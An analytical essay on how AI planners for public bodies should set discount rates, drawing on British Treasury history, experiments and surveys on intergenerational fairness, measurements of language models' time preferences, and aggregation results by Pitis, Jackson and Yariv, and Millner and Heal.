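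An elected president has a good claim to change an ethical weight, but winning an election is no reason to change an estimate of the average return on bonds. One remedy is for elected politicians to choose δ and any limits openly, while an independent body updates growth forecasts and bond yields on a fixed timetable. Britain's five-year review partly does this. Freeman and Groom want it to focus on growth, and to happen sooner if forecasts change substantially or if inflation-adjusted bond yields stay below zero for long. A future government could still abandon the timetable, and an AI planner in the middle of a 50-year programme would have to cope with the change.

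### Political choices inside technical numbers

A discount rate that looks technical can reflect decisions that have little to do with time. Freeman and Groom describe how Britain's standard rate developed, drawing partly on a history by the economist Michael Spackman.

| Date | Standard rate | Main basis | £10bn in year 50 is worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 10% | Rates used by private firms, and pressure on resources after a devaluation | £0.09bn |
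| 1980 | 7% | 5%, plus 2% because officials tended to be too optimistic | £0.3bn |
| 1982 | 5% | The 2% for optimism removed | £0.9bn |
| 2003 | 3.5%, falling after 30 years | The Ramsey rule and an allowance for catastrophe | £2.0bn |
| 2026 | 3%, with the recommended fall after 30 years | An updated Ramsey rule, bond yields, a survey and foreign practice | £2.5bn |

The rate also rose to 6% in the late 1980s. The same future saving was worth almost 30 times as much in 2026 as in 1969, though people had not become that much more patient. In 1969 the government was short of resources, and a high rate was one way to ration them. The extra 2% in 1980 corrected for inflated forecasts, but it penalised a project with distant benefits far more than one with equally inflated forecasts whose benefits came the next year.

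An AI planner makes it easier to keep the discount rate separate from budget limits and forecasting errors. If money is short, its programmers can give it a smaller budget. If departments overstate the benefits of their projects, the planner can reduce their forecasts by the average past error. Whoever sets the discount rate can then defend it as a judgement about time and risk alone.

### People who cannot vote

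A deeper problem with public decision is that many of the people affected are not yet born. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people alive now hold all the power and pay most of the costs, while later generations get most of the benefits and cannot repay them. A majority might therefore vote for a discount rate that favors its own generation.

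An experiment that Hauser published in 2014 with David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak gives some reason for optimism. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. There was a 70% chance that another group would follow, and the players gained nothing by leaving enough for it.

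When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most were willing to leave enough for the next group, but a minority took far more than their share. If four players take 10 each and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is destroyed.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everybody received the median proposal. Groups then consistently sustained the pool. If three players propose 10 and two greedy players propose 20, the median is still 10 and the group takes 50 in total. Voting worked only when it bound everyone, because three players held to 10 cannot make up for two others free to take 20 each.

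Voting may also have reassured people that their restraint would not be wasted. Hauser describes a later American study by Andre and colleagues in which participants thought 51% of others were willing to fight climate change, when the true figure was 62%. Telling them this increased their donations to a climate charity.

The experiment is good evidence that a binding vote can restrain a selfish minority, but weaker evidence that voters would choose a fair discount rate. The players knew exactly how much they could safely take, and sharing equally required each of them to give up only 10 units. Nobody knows the safe limit for a climate or a health service, and the present burden may be much larger. The players also voted on a limit, which supports the idea that the public can decide limits more easily than rates.

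Wales has tried giving future people an official advocate. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner who can review what they do and make recommendations but cannot veto a decision. The Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport in 2019 after the commissioner opposed it, but ministers also had to consider its cost and environmental damage, so we can't tell how much difference the Act made. The Act does not set a discount rate, so an AI planner could comply with a similar duty by listing long-term effects and giving them almost no weight.

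The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who founded a movement called Future Design, asks some participants in a decision to speak for people who will live later. In a 2017 laboratory study by Saijo and colleagues, groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more for the groups after them. The sustainable option was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to represent later groups. Saijo's collaborators also tried the method in the town of Yahaba, where some residents planned as if they were living in 2060.

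This is a large effect for such a simple change. However, the representatives may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want, and people imagining 2060 can only guess what its residents will need. The method is probably most useful for choosing limits and comparing whole plans, because a person asked to speak for 2060 has no obvious way to choose between 2% and 3%.

### What AI rules require developers to disclose

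People can challenge a planner's weights only if they know them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must document for regulators what each system is designed to optimise for and how its parameters matter, but they need not publish this documentation. A planner that controls safety equipment in a water network would probably count as high-risk, while one that divides a ministry's budget might not. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties beyond their original start date of August 2026.

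Under Britain's transparency standard, central government departments publish records of important algorithmic tools, including what each tool is for, how it works and how officials use it. Neither the British standard nor the AI Act specifically requires documentation of a discount factor or an attitude to risk.

A rule that asked only for γ would not help much, because γ means little without the length of each step. A useful disclosure would also state:

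- the length of each step and the date at which the planner stops counting
- whether rewards measure pounds or welfare
- how the planner treats risk, including any adjustment to the discount rate
- any limits or separate weight on reserve capacity
- who chose these settings and when they will next review them.

It should also show which settings would reverse the planner's main recommendations. Residents with no general preference between a 2% and a 3% rate will still care if the choice decides whether their town gets a flood defence.

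### Public limits with learned local values

Public decision can be combined with learning from people's choices. A government has the authority to choose the weight on the next century, and people's behaviour reveals little about how much weight they give it. Behaviour can show how people compare harms within a single year, which is useful because a government knows little about which valve or ward matters most in a particular town.

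Britain is already moving towards such a division without AI. The Treasury is testing business cases for whole areas in Plymouth, Liverpool, Birmingham and Port Talbot. In each case, local and national bodies plan housing, transport and other projects together. Every area would still use the national discount rate, and Freeman and Groom advise against separate regional rates.

For the water company, a regulator could set the discount rate, require the company to be able to recover from losing half its crews, and set a date for reviewing both. The planner would then ask customers to compare harms, such as a day without water and a week of low pressure, assuming that everything afterwards would be the same in either case. It would use their answers to choose the best repair schedule within the regulator's limits.

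Learned values can also introduce an unfairness that the regulator has to correct. Suppose households in a rich town would each pay £100 to avoid a day without water, while households in a town with half the income would pay £50. A planner that used these figures unweighted would repair the rich town's pipes first. Under Freeman and Groom's recommended weights, a pound counts about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income, so the poorer households' £50 counts as about £119 and the planner would repair their pipes first. Customers' choices provide the £50 and the £100, but a public body has to set the 2.4, which is a judgement about equality.

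The planner must also not treat the regulator's limits as another preference to learn. If customers consistently choose lower bills over spare crews, the planner should report this to the regulator and keep the 40 crews in the meantime. The regulator would then have to decide how much weight to give the wishes of today's customers, since the decision also affects people who will depend on the same pipes in 50 years.

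## Are people's preferences a sound guide to the future's claims?

If the water company's customers consistently choose lower bills over spare crews, the regulator needs to know why. They may care little about the people who will use the pipes in 50 years. They may instead think a severe shock is unlikely, doubt that extra crews would help, or have misread the question. Only indifference to later users bears on how much those users should count, but a planner that learns from the choices alone couldn't tell which reason was behind them.

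Even with better measurement, a planner could survey only people who are alive now, not those who will be born in 2070. Defenders of learning from people's preferences can reply that members of parliament and regulators are alive now too. This is a fair reply, and it narrows the dispute to what present people's choices express. They may express a considered judgement about later generations, which a planner could use, or they may mostly reflect impatience, poor information and the wording of the question.

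### Impatience about one's own money

Most studies of time preference offer people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. Estimates of the yearly discount rate from such choices run from −6% to infinity, and decades of research have not narrowed the range. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and reported in 2022 that very different populations departed from constant discounting in similar ways. People's willingness to wait varied with inequality and financial conditions in their country. Taking the money now is sensible where savings lose value quickly, so a planner that copied local discount rates might give future citizens the least weight in the least stable economies.

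Much of what looks like impatience may be a preference for certainty. In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the 100. When they offered another group a 50% chance of each payment, with the same amounts and delay, only 39% chose the earlier one.

Even a clean measure of people's impatience about money would not be a measure of how much a planner should discount other people's future welfare. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive later. A minister who empties an epidemic reserve takes from people who never agreed to it, unlike someone who spends a pension early and has less in their own old age.

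Caring less about strangers is also different from discounting for time. A woman might give her child's welfare twice the weight of a stranger's, whether the stranger lives now or in 2100. A planner choosing between strangers today and strangers in 2100 would be wrong to treat her as impatient.

### Future lives and the wording of the question

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked 3,000 households directly about saving other people's lives now or in the future. The typical respondent valued saving one life now as much as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7.4% a year for the first 25 years and 2.7% a year for the next 75.

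Suppose that building the epidemic reserve causes 1,000 deaths now through cancelled treatment and saves an expected 2,500 lives in 50 years. If every life counts equally, the planner should build it. At the exchange rates from the survey, one life now is worth about 12 in 50 years, so the reserve would have to save about 12,000 lives to justify building it.

Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that such results depend heavily on how the question is asked. He put different versions to 401 people, and many of the versions revealed no preference for the present generation. In one version, people chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Four fifths chose the even split. If a generation is 25 years, the exchange rates that Cropper and colleagues found would make the even split worth only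 about 125 present lives, so people who held those rates should have chosen to save the 300.

People consider different things depending on how a question is framed. When choosing between saving one life now and several in a century, they may think that medicine could have solved the problem by then. When shown a list of three generations, they may think about fairness. Framing also affects trivial choices. When George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would rather eat at a fine French restaurant in one month or in two, most chose one month. When the options also mentioned dinner at home in the other month, most preferred to go to the restaurant in the second month.

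The largest British study, *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017), used the three-generation format in a national face-to-face survey of about 10,000 adults. Each person chose one of three policies that would cost the same. One would save 3 million lives in their own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. Another would save none in their own and 3 million in each of the others. A middle option would save 2 million in each generation in one version of the survey, and 1, 2 and 3 million respectively in the other. Other groups answered similar questions about preventing disastrous floods.

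| Choice | Lives, middle option 2-2-2 | Lives, middle option 1-2-3 | Floods, middle option 2-2-2 | Floods, middle option 1-2-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most for own generation | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| Nothing for own generation | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| Middle option | 54% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Every health policy saves 6 million lives in total, so anyone who gives later lives even slightly less weight should choose the first policy. At most 32% did so on either subject. Graham and colleagues conclude that concern for future generations is a common value, and that standard economic appraisal assumes otherwise.

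The results are less helpful for choosing a number. Somebody who counts all lives equally has no reason to prefer one health policy over another, yet no more than 8% said they had no preference. The middle option was almost equally popular whether it shared the benefits evenly or gave three times as much to the grandchildren's generation as to the respondent's own, so many people may have just avoided the extremes. The words "your grandchildren's generation" also suggest family, which may produce more generous answers than a question about strangers in 2150.

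A planner can't derive a single weight for future lives from these studies. But they are evidence against the assumption that the public has a steep, settled discount rate for other generations that a planner only has to measure.

### Voters and disaster preparedness

Votes might seem better evidence than surveys, because the choices in surveys are hypothetical. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so they compared each county's results in years with more spending with its results in years with less.

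Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at roughly $27,000 a vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Governments accordingly spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness.

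Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in the next four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after discounting. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, and the most urgent projects probably came first, so extra spending would achieve less. Even preventing about $1.60 of damage per dollar would make preparedness a good investment.

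Impatience alone is an unlikely explanation. A person would have to discount at about 65% a year to see no gain in spending $1 to save $7.37 four years later. Healy and Malhotra also tested for short-sightedness and found little sign of it, since voters rewarded relief about equally whether it came in the last year before an election or over the last three years. Voters did reward payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness spending is for shared needs.

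The pattern extends beyond the United States. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans, although the plans reduced the harm disasters did to town budgets.

Researchers get a different answer when they ask people directly. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100m between preparedness and relief. Respondents given no further information allocated an average of $44m to preparedness, while its share of actual federal spending in Healy and Malhotra's data was about 6%. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, report from a national survey experiment that the public is equally interested in preparedness and relief.

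*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023), a study of Malawi, proposes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief, but doubt that preparedness will work. If so, a planner that learned from their votes would mistake distrust of the government for indifference to the future, and would neglect preparedness even if the planner could carry it out well.

### Better information and choices made for others

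Supporters of learning from people's preferences can accept all this and still argue that planners should learn from choices made under better conditions. People might give sounder answers when they know the facts, have discussed them with others, or are choosing for someone else.

Bechtel and Mannino told one group of respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100bn to $7bn. This group gave preparedness about $5m more of the $100m than people who received no information. Respondents who described themselves as the most patient gave it only about $2m more than the least patient, and personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference. The information therefore affected answers more than a large difference in patience did, but the message also stated that preparedness was much cheaper than relief, so some people may have been following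 a strong hint.

Discussion can have larger effects. In the late 1990s, eight Texas electricity companies invited random samples of their customers to spend a weekend reading briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four fifths. This is encouraging for the water company, because customers accepted higher bills. However, the energy policy they were choosing also benefited them, so their answers don't show how much weight they would give to people a century away.

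Choosing for others seems to weaken the pull of immediate rewards. In a 2011 study, Konstanze Albrecht and colleagues scanned the brains of people choosing between earlier and later payments, for themselves or for someone else. Regions that responded to an immediate payment for the chooser did not respond to one for someone else. In the Japanese experiments on Future Design, assigning one member of a group to speak for later groups also made the sustainable choice more common. Both results suggest that people can set their own impatience aside, but neither shows that they then agree on how much the future should count.

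The results of deliberation may also depend on who chooses the experts and writes the briefings. A briefing that opens with extinction risk may produce different weights from one that opens with hospital waiting lists. A planner that learned from the results would partly be learning the organisers' views.

### Language models as planners and advisers

An organisation that distrusts people's answers might ask a language model instead, or use one as its planner. The model would have its own tendencies in choices between present and future benefits, and researchers have started to measure them.

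In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later. The answers give a number k, such that a payment of A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. A higher k means less patience. In an earlier study, people had an average k of 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth $72 now. Versions of Claude and Gemini had a k of 0.0016, which makes the same payment worth $95.

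A k of 0.0016 looks patient only by the standard of short delays. If the same formula held for 50 years, a payment due at the end would keep about 3% of its value, as it would at a constant discount rate of 7% a year.

The formula failed even for short delays when the researchers raised the later payment step by step until the model changed its answer. No stable discount function fits the answers they got. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the average k rose from 0.0025 on the questionnaire to 0.076 in this search, and it varied enormously between questions. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

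*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a different oddity in the same small model. When the researchers varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting, with the model's reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, which is the reverse of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as people do.

Larger models do better on some tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some prompts, the money had to arrive within one to five years to be useful, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option came first. The Claude models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. This shows that they can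 respect a deadline, which is useful in a planner, but it doesn't measure how much weight they would give to the distant future. With a 50-year horizon, GPT-5.4 chose the same option regardless of order for only 73% of the pairs.

Prompts can change a model's choices, though unreliably. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them choices involving around 20 cents and a few weeks' delay. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the direction they were told to. Grok-3 gave identical answers throughout, while GPT-4o's answers were scattered and tended to move in the opposite direction. The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through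 a disaster.

The test is too coarse to guide public planning. Its most patient score is 0.95 for a delay of a few weeks, which compounds to about half or less over a year. A model that discounts at 1% a year and one that discounts at 50% would get the same score.

Researchers can also shift a model's choices by changing its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity of the newer Qwen3-4B, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to turn an even chance into 77%. Slightly stronger interventions made its writing worse. When Tak and colleagues prompted a model to be fearful, it refused almost every gamble. Changing its internal activity to induce emotions had smaller and less reliable effects. Neither method is nearly precise enough to set a model's discount rate at 1.5% instead of 3%, and the fear result suggests that an alarming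 tone in a briefing could change how much a planner spends on insurance.

None of these measurements is evidence about what people want. A model's answers depend on the text it learned from, its later training and the prompt, and its developer can change them without anybody's values changing. Even a model with perfectly stable answers might only be repeating a rate common in economics textbooks. Researchers also can't assume that a model will imitate people correctly. Heroin users in the earlier study were about twice as impatient as other people, but when Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to act as a heroin user and reason step by step, it usually chose to wait. It once accepted a 117-day delay for the same $54, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control.

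There would be some reason to trust a model as a predictor if its answers repeatedly matched those of real people on new questions, but the evidence would then come from the people. For the planner's own weights, it is sensible to state the discount rate as an instruction and test whether the model applies it. Examiners could ask the model to rank the same projects at 1.5% and at 3%, varying the order and wording, and compare its rankings with those calculated directly at each rate.

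### What would settle the matter

The best way to test whether people have usable views about the future would be to ask them about the same decision in several ways. For the reserve that results in 1,000 deaths now but saves 2,500 lives in 50 years, researchers could ask one random sample how many later lives are worth one today, ask another to choose between complete plans, and ask a third to vote on a levy they would actually have to pay. If nearly all the methods implied that one life now is worth fewer than 2.5 later ones, a planner could build the reserve with some confidence that it was following public opinion, even if the exact answers differed. If the verdict changed with the method, as existing studies suggest it might, there would be no settled preference for the planner to learn.

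Deliberation needs a similar check. Several groups could discuss the decision separately, some with briefings written by supporters of the reserve and others with briefings by its opponents. Their conclusions would deserve more weight than a quick survey if the groups ended closer together than they began and still held their views six months later, but less if each group followed its briefing.

Even stable, well-informed answers might favour the people giving them. To estimate this bias, researchers could ask people what the public of 1976 should have given up to protect people today, and what they themselves would give up to protect the public of 2076, with the same costs, benefits and probabilities in both questions. If people consistently said the public of 1976 should have given up more than they would give up themselves, the regulator would have a reason to give future customers more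 weight than today's customers do.

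## Can one objective serve people who disagree about time?

Even if a regulator knew exactly how much weight each customer gave to the future, the customers would still disagree, and a planner can maximise only one objective. One compromise is to average their discount factors, but this can make the planner reject a plan that everybody prefers, as Jackson and Yariv (2012) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice*.

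In their example, one person cares only about this year (γ = 0) and another counts every year equally (γ = 1). The planner must choose one plan for both. A steady plan gives each person 1 unit of welfare a year for three years, and an uneven plan gives each person 1.1, then 0.4, then 1.6.

| | Steady plan | Uneven plan |
|---|---|---|
| Person with γ = 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Person with γ = 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
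| Planner with the average, γ = 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.7 |

Both people prefer the uneven plan, but the planner chooses the steady one. Its γ of 0.5 gives the third year a weight of 0.25, while the two people's weights for that year are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The planner can correct this by averaging people's weights for each year, which ranks plans in the same way as adding up everybody's discounted welfare. It then chooses the uneven plan, which scores 2.1 to the steady plan's 2. Weitzman combined uncertain discount rates in the same way. However, a planner that does this may keep changing which plan it prefers.

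### A planner that never starts work

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Value today |
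|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

Today, the agent values playing today at 0.5 and working today at 0.3. It values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, and work stays ahead on every later day. Its best plan is therefore to play today and work every day after that. But if it recalculates tomorrow, playing that day will be worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so it will play again. An agent that recalculates every day keeps postponing work and ends up following the plan it ranked last.

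A health planner could postpone the epidemic reserve in the same way if some of the people it served mainly wanted treatment now and others mainly wanted protection later. Every year its plan would show construction starting the following year, so nobody reading a single year's plan would see anything wrong.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that this is a general problem, using four conditions that most people would want a planner to meet:

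- **Rational choice under uncertainty.** Each person's preferences and the planner's satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These require a consistent ranking that ignores whatever two gambles have in common and has no sudden jumps, and they allow us to represent the ranking by an expected value.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Each person, and the planner, ranks tomorrow's options today in the same order as they will tomorrow.
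- **Pareto indifference.** If every person is indifferent between two plans, so is the planner.
- **Technical conditions.** The method works for any combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

If there are at least three different policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, no method of combining preferences meets all four conditions. The proof for two people runs roughly as follows:

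1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first and third conditions require the planner to score plans by a fixed weighted sum of the two people's values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant.
2. Take two plans that begin with the same action and differ from tomorrow onwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which each person will prefer the first plan tomorrow. Judged today, these amounts shrink to γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂, so the planner's preference for the first plan is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
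3. Dynamic consistency gives the planner a discount factor γ of its own, so its preference must also equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
4. Choose two plans between which only the first person is indifferent. D₁ is then zero, so γ must equal γ₂. Choosing two plans between which only the second person is indifferent shows that γ must equal γ₁.
5. Both can be true only if γ₁ = γ₂, so the method fails whenever people's discount factors differ.

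Pareto indifference is a very weak demand, since it doesn't require the planner to follow even a unanimous preference. Dynamic consistency is more open to question, because people may have good reasons to reconsider a plan. Pitis also points out that the difficulty would disappear if there were one correct time preference for the planner to apply to everybody. A government that publishes a single discount rate also removes the difficulty. Its planner can then combine people's views about everything except time, although those who disagree with the rate may feel overruled.

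Economists had already found similar results. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's objective follows unanimous preferences and meets their definition of time consistency, it must use one member's discount factor and ignore the rest. They also show that adding up people's discounted welfare always produces present bias. For example, if people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on period t is 1/t, which is hyperbolic discounting even though no member discounts hyperbolically.

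### Weights that depend on history

Pitis avoids this problem by letting the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's own discount factor. If work and play both start with a weight of 1, their weights after one step are 0.9 and 0.5. Work is then worth 0.27 and play 0.25, as the agent expected the day before, so it keeps to its plan and starts work.

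The reward for an action now depends on elapsed time as well as the current state, so the planning problem no longer fits an ordinary Markov decision process. Adding one number per person to the state, to record how that person's weight has changed, fixes this with little added complexity.

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) derives the same changing weights and explains that a planner using them keeps time consistency but gives up time invariance, which means judging the future by the same standard at every date. When people's discount factors differ, a planner that gives weight to more than one of them can have either property but not both. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv found inconsistency unavoidable only because they assumed time invariance.

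In Millner and Heal's illustration, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner returning after those ten years would divide what is left equally again, taking from Bertha's savings to fund more spending by Ada. A time-consistent planner would leave Bertha's savings alone. If the yearly discount factors were 0.9 for Ada and 0.95 for Bertha, its weights would have moved over the ten years from 50% each to 37% for Ada and 63% for Bertha. This seems fair, because Ada has already had the early consumption she wanted.

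The case for changing weights is less convincing when different people are alive later. Under these weights, the first generation's preferences determine all later decisions, and impatient people born in 2070 would have little influence because the plan had already favored impatient people in 2026. Millner and Heal give the example of a country that discovers oil and decides in each generation how much to extract. They expect each generation to apply its own views, whatever the first one planned.

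Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the planner mixes the weights it has inherited with those of the people alive now, giving the inherited weights a share of η. If η = 1, the planner always follows the first generation's plan, and if η = 0, it plans afresh at every step using only the weights of the people then alive.

To test this, Pitis changed the agent's preferences gradually over ten steps, until it valued play only as an occasional break.

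| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first decision-maker gets 97% of the highest possible value, and later ones still get the occasional play they want. The planner gives up some time consistency to give weight to later generations' preferences.

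The method is promising, but this is one small example, and someone has to choose η. The planner also needs a common scale for comparing the welfare of people at different dates. Pitis treats that as an ethical question and leaves it open.

### Why the best plan needs memory

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, by Bahmani and colleagues, shows how much a group can lose if its planner doesn't keep track of time. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3m a year. If they spend a year expanding it, each loses $1m that year and earns $6m in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

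| When they expand | Value to Alice ($m) | Value to Bob ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob would rather never expand, but their combined total is highest if they wait two years. The first year of delay costs Alice about $0.7m and gains Bob $1.7m. A third year would cost Alice $0.3m and gain Bob only $0.2m, because Bob discounts later years more steeply than Alice does.

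The hotel is in the same state throughout the wait, so a planner that looks only at the current state must do the same thing every year. It expands at once or never. Choosing at random helps a little. If the planner expands with a one-in-four chance each year, the expected total is about $13.7m. It has to count the years to reach $14.1m. A planner that recalculated the best plan every year without counting the years would always decide to wait two more, so it would never expand the hotel.

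Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that requires the planner to track only the current state and the step number. For a limited number of steps, the planner's action depends on both. After that, it permanently follows the plan that is best for the most patient person, and considers the others only to break ties. A computer can find such a plan in polynomial time, which means that the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

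This holds as long as no two discount factors are almost identical. In an extreme example with factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, the planner must calculate about 120,000 steps before it can switch to the permanent plan. Public discount rates usually differ by much more than that.

Removing a planner's memory to simplify it can reduce welfare and make the best plan harder to find. Deciding whether any plan without memory reaches a given total is NP-hard, even for two people with identical rewards, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

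The permanent switch to the most patient person's plan may surprise the others. Suppose one citizen in ten discounts at 1% a year and the rest at 3%. For effects more than about 112 years away, the one in ten outweigh everyone else. This follows from adding up discounted welfare, which doesn't require the majority's agreement.

### Votes and later generations

Voting avoids adding up welfare, but Jackson and Yariv show that majority preferences can form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide which plan wins. The earlier example produces a cycle if it also includes a third person with γ = 0.5 and a third plan that gives 1.2, 0.4 and 1.3. Two of the three people prefer the uneven plan to the steady one, two prefer the third plan to the uneven one, and two prefer the steady plan to the third.

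Simpler choices don't have this problem. If the difference between two plans moves steadily in one direction over time, people's preferences between them are ordered by patience, so if the most and least patient people prefer the same plan, everyone in between does too. A regulator could ask the public to vote on plans that differ mainly in how much they shift from now to later, but should be wary of votes on plans whose good and bad years alternate.

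Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep a constant discount factor by changing what counts as unanimity. Their planner has to follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it. Suppose each person in the first example lives for one year and has a successor with the same discount factor. The uneven plan gives the second-year successor of the person with γ = 0 only 0.4 instead of 1, so that successor objects. The plan no longer has unanimous support, so the planner can use the average γ and choose the steady plan.

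Feng and Ke prove that some constant discount factors then let the planner take account of everyone. If people differ enough in what gives them welfare and the plan runs for long enough, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person is in the long run. They see this as support for a rate of pure time preference near zero.

The result is a good argument against the claim that mathematics forces a planner to change its mind or obey a dictator. It is a weaker argument for a particular discount rate, since a few unusually patient citizens could determine the limit. The planner also needs to know what people not yet born will want. In Feng and Ke's main model, children inherit their parents' preferences.

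### Declining rates and reopened plans

Discount rates that are lower for the more distant future can also make a planner abandon its plans, whether the rates fall because people disagree or because growth is uncertain. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to people who discount at 1.4% and people who discount at 5.5%. It is considering a £4bn reserve that would be ready in year 40 and save an expected £10bn in an epidemic 50 years later.

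| When the planner decides | Cost | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | £1.4bn | £1.5bn | Build in year 40 |
| Year 40, starting again with equal weights | £4bn | £2.8bn | Cancel |
| Year 40, with weights carried forward | £4bn | £4.3bn | Build |

If the planner starts again with equal weights, it cancels the reserve even though only the date has changed. If it carries the weights forward, as described by Pitis and by Millner and Heal, the people who discount at 1.4% have 83% of the weight by year 40, and the planner keeps to its decision.

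The schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended for standard British projects can cause a similar reversal. A reserve costing £2.75bn in year 40 would pass today, because the present value of its saving is £0.97bn and that of its cost is £0.89bn. If the planner restarted the schedule in year 40, the saving would be worth only £2.5bn and the reserve would fail. When rates decline because growth is uncertain, the planner should use what it has learned about growth by year 40, and that evidence may justify cancelling the reserve. A planner that simply restarted the schedule would ignore it.

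*Variance strikes back* (2025) recounts two strategies that the economist Robert Strotz described for someone who foresees such conflicts. One is to commit to today's plan. The other, consistent planning, is to choose the best plan that one's later selves will follow. Consistent planning would not help the procrastinating agent if its later selves ignored the past, because they would all act the same way. The hotel's owners would likewise keep waiting, since expanding this year gives a lower total than any delay.

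Commitment solves both problems but prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Pitis suggests committing for a fixed number of steps and then choosing again. The table shows what this would achieve in the original work-and-play example.

| When the agent chooses again | What it does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | always plays | 1.00 |
| Every 5 steps | plays once in 5 | 2.78 |
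| Every 10 steps | plays once in 10 | 3.04 |
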